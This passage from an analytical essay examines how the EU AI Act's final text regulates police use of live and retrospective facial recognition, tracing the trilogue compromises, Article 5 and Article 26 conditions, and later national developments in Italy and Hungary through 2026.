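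Supporters of exceptions accept the scanning and rely on limits of time and place. Breyer thought such limits would be window dressing, because at any moment police are looking for thousands of people under judges' orders. This is a strong objection to the exception for suspects. Unlike a search for a missing child, which ends when the child is found, the search for suspects never ends, so police could always have a reason to keep the cameras running. EDRi noted that the Commission's list of offences even included smuggling exotic plants.

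The exception for missing children would work only if cameras were already in place, since police can hardly install them across a city within three hours of a disappearance. The law could require police to keep the identification software off until a judge approved its use. Whether that is enough depends on how far people trust the police, the courts and future governments to respect the limit. Cameras can also be used for other purposes, such as behavioural analysis. According to EDRi, a proposal to ban the kind that France wanted for the 2024 Olympics failed in June by 27 votes.

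Courts may accept safeguards that campaigners do not. In 2026 a British court ruled that London's policy complied with human rights law, according to the Metropolitan Police, whereas Amnesty holds that no use of the technology can comply. The force has since kept the Croydon cameras as part of its regular operations and, SC Media reports, planned to put more in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

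## What the final law kept

Parliament's negotiators did not keep the complete ban on live facial recognition. The final law lets police use the technology for three purposes, nearly the same three the plenary had rejected in June 2023, but attaches more conditions than the Commission had proposed.

### The trade-off in the trilogues

When the talks began, the member states wanted to give police more freedom than the Commission had proposed. Their position of December 2022 extended the exception for suspects to any offence that national law punished with at least five years in prison, according to *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement* by Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas (2023). The two legal scholars sided with the Council and called Parliament's approach to policing flawed.

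Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* describes a bargain that Parliament was considering by the autumn. Police could use live identification to find a missing person, prevent terrorism or locate someone suspected of a major crime. The draft defined major crimes as those with a maximum sentence of at least five years and named murder, rape, kidnapping and arms trafficking among them. In return, the Act would ban untargeted face scraping, emotion recognition at work and in education, and tools that infer people's politics or sexuality from biometric data.

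Parliament had already voted for all of those bans in June, so its negotiators were giving up one part of their mandate to save others.

The final round of talks lasted more than 37 hours and ended in a deal on 8 December 2023. The two committees approved it on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

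The plenary then approved the deal on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to European Parliament figures, 153 of the 158 EPP members who took part voted for it, as did 58 of the 64 Greens, whose group had campaigned for the ban. Only The Left mostly opposed it, by 21 votes to 4, with 4 abstentions.

Members voted on the whole agreement as a single amendment, so nobody could reject the police exceptions and keep the rest. The result therefore does not mean that most members had changed their minds about live facial recognition. Agence Europe (2024) reported that many members had praised their negotiators' achievements in the debate the day before.

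### When police may use live identification

The AI Act became Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5(1)(h), which RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* reproduces, bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
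- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a person suspected of a listed offence, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence.

An offence counts for the last purpose only if it appears in Annex II of the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The annex includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking and armed robbery. Under the Council's version, a long enough maximum sentence would have been sufficient on its own.

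Before police can switch on a system, several things have to happen:

1. The member state must pass a law that allows live use, says for which purposes and offences, and sets the rules for authorisation. It must notify the Commission within 30 days of adopting these rules, and it may choose stricter ones than the Act's.
2. The police force must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database.
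3. A judicial authority or an independent administrative authority must approve each use. It has to be satisfied that the use is necessary and proportionate, and that the police have kept the time, area and people covered to what is strictly necessary.

In an urgent case, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They may also register the system late. The article doesn't allow a similar delay for the impact assessment, so a force that wants to look for an abducted child within the first few hours would need to have completed the assessment in advance.

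Police must also notify the national data protection and market surveillance authorities of each use. These authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes totals. No one may take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output.

Under Article 5(2), police may use a live system "only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". This is hard to reconcile with the list of purposes. The condition suits a search for a named fugitive, whose photograph police already have, but the list also appears to allow police to identify an unknown suspect.

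### How close the law came to what the plenary had rejected

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | EPP plan, as its members described it | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose live use is banned | Police | Everyone | Unclear | Police |
| Search for missing people | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Prevention of terrorism | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search for suspects | Arrest-warrant offences, maximum sentence of 3 years or more | Banned | Allowed; one member gave a 3-year threshold | Annex II offences, maximum sentence of 4 years or more |
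| Approval | Judge or independent authority | Not applicable | Judge | Judicial or independent authority |
| Urgent cases | Approval during or after use | Not applicable | Some members wanted approval beforehand | Request within 24 hours |
| Rights assessment before live use | No | Not applicable | Not mentioned | Yes |

The EPP got what it wanted on the main question, since the law includes all three exceptions it had asked for. The differences from the Commission's text are a shorter list of offences, a sentence threshold one year higher and a set of procedural duties. The law's authorisation rules are looser than several EPP members had promised the chamber, because an administrative body can approve live use and police can begin before approval is given.

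Parliament also lost its ban on live identification by private companies. Article 5 leaves these uses to the EU's general data protection rules, which restrict how biometric data is processed but do not ban live identification outright.

### Searches of recorded footage

Parliament had banned these searches in Article 5, with an exception for police. The negotiators instead classed them as high-risk and put the conditions in Article 26, which covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems.

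Paragraph 10 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires police who search recordings for a suspect or a convicted person to request approval beforehand or within 48 hours. An administrative body can give the approval if a court can review its decision. The search can concern any criminal offence, whereas Parliament had wanted to limit such searches to serious crimes and require a judge's prior approval.

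Police need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption is large, since it covers cases where investigators have a robber's face on film and want a name. Benifei had reassured the chamber in 2023 that a judge could let police search footage after a crime, but under the final law police will often not need a judge's permission.

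The article fixes a problem in Parliament's text, which would not have allowed a search of recordings for a child who had wandered off. The article permits searches for a specific missing person and forbids untargeted ones with no link to a crime, a threat or a disappearance. The 48-hour limit partly addresses Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas's warning that waiting for a judge could let a perpetrator escape.

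### Parliament's other demands

Parliament kept more of its other bans, though most became narrower. The ban on untargeted face scraping survived almost intact. Emotion recognition is illegal at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but police and border guards may use it. Predictive policing is illegal only when a system assesses an individual's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits, so police can still use the group and location-based predictions that Parliament had wanted to stop. The duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies using AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance, not to most deployers of high-risk systems. Parliament's rules for foundation models became rules for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Parliament, providers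 of these models must comply with copyright law and publish summaries of their training content, and those whose models could pose systemic risks must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report incidents. The legal article *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the Act contains more bans than the Commission had proposed.

### National laws and the dispute over Italy

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to interpret them, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Police still cannot use live identification in a country without a national law on it.

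On 24 June 2026, Italy's government sent parliament a draft decree to adapt national law to the AI Act (Camera dei Deputati, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026). Written evidence to the chamber (Camera dei Deputati, 2026) called biometric identification the most problematic part of the draft. It distinguished live use for prevention, live use in criminal proceedings, and later searches of footage from places and events with public-order concerns. In *AI Act all'italiana*, Padella (2026) objected that police could build facial databases of everyone at a public event, and argued that weak controls might make the EU's safeguards meaningless.

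On 30 July a Commission spokesperson responded that the AI Act bans facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces, La Provincia Unica Tv's *Ue* (2026) reports. This overstated the ban, because the Act lets Italy allow live use within the limits of Article 5. The warning still had an effect, as a parliamentary committee put off its vote on the draft and government sources said Italy would respect EU law, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026).

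The cabinet approved a revised decree on 4 August. According to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026), the decree's article on live facial recognition for prevention covers both serious threats, such as terrorism, and searches for missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Police must compare faces with a database made for that one operation and delete the database when the authorisation expires.

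The government also tightened the rules on recorded footage. Police may keep images from squares, stadiums and marches for seven days but may not process the faces in advance, according to *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026). After a crime, they may use facial recognition only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect. This is much stricter than the AI Act, which does not even require approval for the first identification of a suspect.

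Who authorises live use remained contentious. The committee's rapporteur first proposed a judge, but the opinion the committee adopted refers to the "competent magistrate", a term that in Italy includes prosecutors. Opposition members walked out before the vote, according to Cinelli (2026), in *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera*. The deputy justice minister said prosecutors and judges would share the task but did not explain how. Il Post, citing the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, describes a procedure in which the prosecutor decides. In urgent cases, police can begin after telling the prosecutor, even orally. They then have 24 hours to request authorisation, and the prosecutor has another 24 to answer, so a live system could run for two days without approval.

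Prosecutors represent one side in a criminal case, so their approval is a weaker check than a judge's. Their approval may also be open to legal challenge. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Prokuratuur*, an Estonian case on phone records, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to such data. The AI Act is worded differently. It accepts approval by a "judicial authority", a phrase the court could interpret more broadly.

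On 10 September, a post on a news aggregator, Zazoom's *Riconoscimento facciale il decreto del Governo tarda* (2026), described the decree as still awaiting formal approval. By 1 October, Italy had switched on live facial recognition and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency was monitoring such systems in Europe, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026).

### Hungary and the line between live and later searches

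In March 2025 Hungary's parliament restricted assemblies on child-protection grounds, in a measure aimed at the Budapest Pride march. It also let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned event. Attending was a minor offence punishable by a fine, far below the Act's four-year threshold for live identification, so police could not lawfully have used that method to find participants.

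However, Article 5 may not apply if officers photograph a crowd and compare the faces later. To prevent evasion, the Act counts identification after a "limited short delay" as real-time, but it does not define that delay in minutes or hours. Tens of thousands of people marched in June 2025 despite the ban. For someone deciding whether to join, it would have made little difference whether police identified them that afternoon or the following week. This supports Ernst's and Rooken's view that Parliament should have banned both real-time and later identification.

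### Whether the exceptions have widened

Rooken had predicted in 2023 that any exceptions would gradually spread to more people. So far, the EU has not added to the list of permitted purposes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left the rules on live identification unchanged. It added bans to Article 5 on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026.

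The same regulation weakened protection by postponing the duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those duties include the rule on searches of recorded footage. Under a separate transitional provision, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless the systems' design changes significantly before then. If the negotiators had left the rule on recorded footage in Article 5, where Parliament had put it, it would have applied from February 2025 with the other bans.

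Italy provides evidence for both sides. Its government chose to use an optional exception, and its parliament went from requiring a judge's approval to accepting a prosecutor's. But under pressure from Brussels, the government dropped the advance processing of faces at public events. The Hungarian law fits Rooken's prediction better, because it extended facial recognition to people whose only offence was attending a march.

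Less than two years of practice is too little to settle the question, especially since Rooken was describing a gradual process. Experience so far suggests that the list of purposes in Article 5 is harder to loosen than the rules around it, such as those on who gives approval, what counts as live and when the duties begin. The Commission's annual reports should make this easier to judge, because national authorities must tell the Commission how many requests for live use they received and how many were approved.
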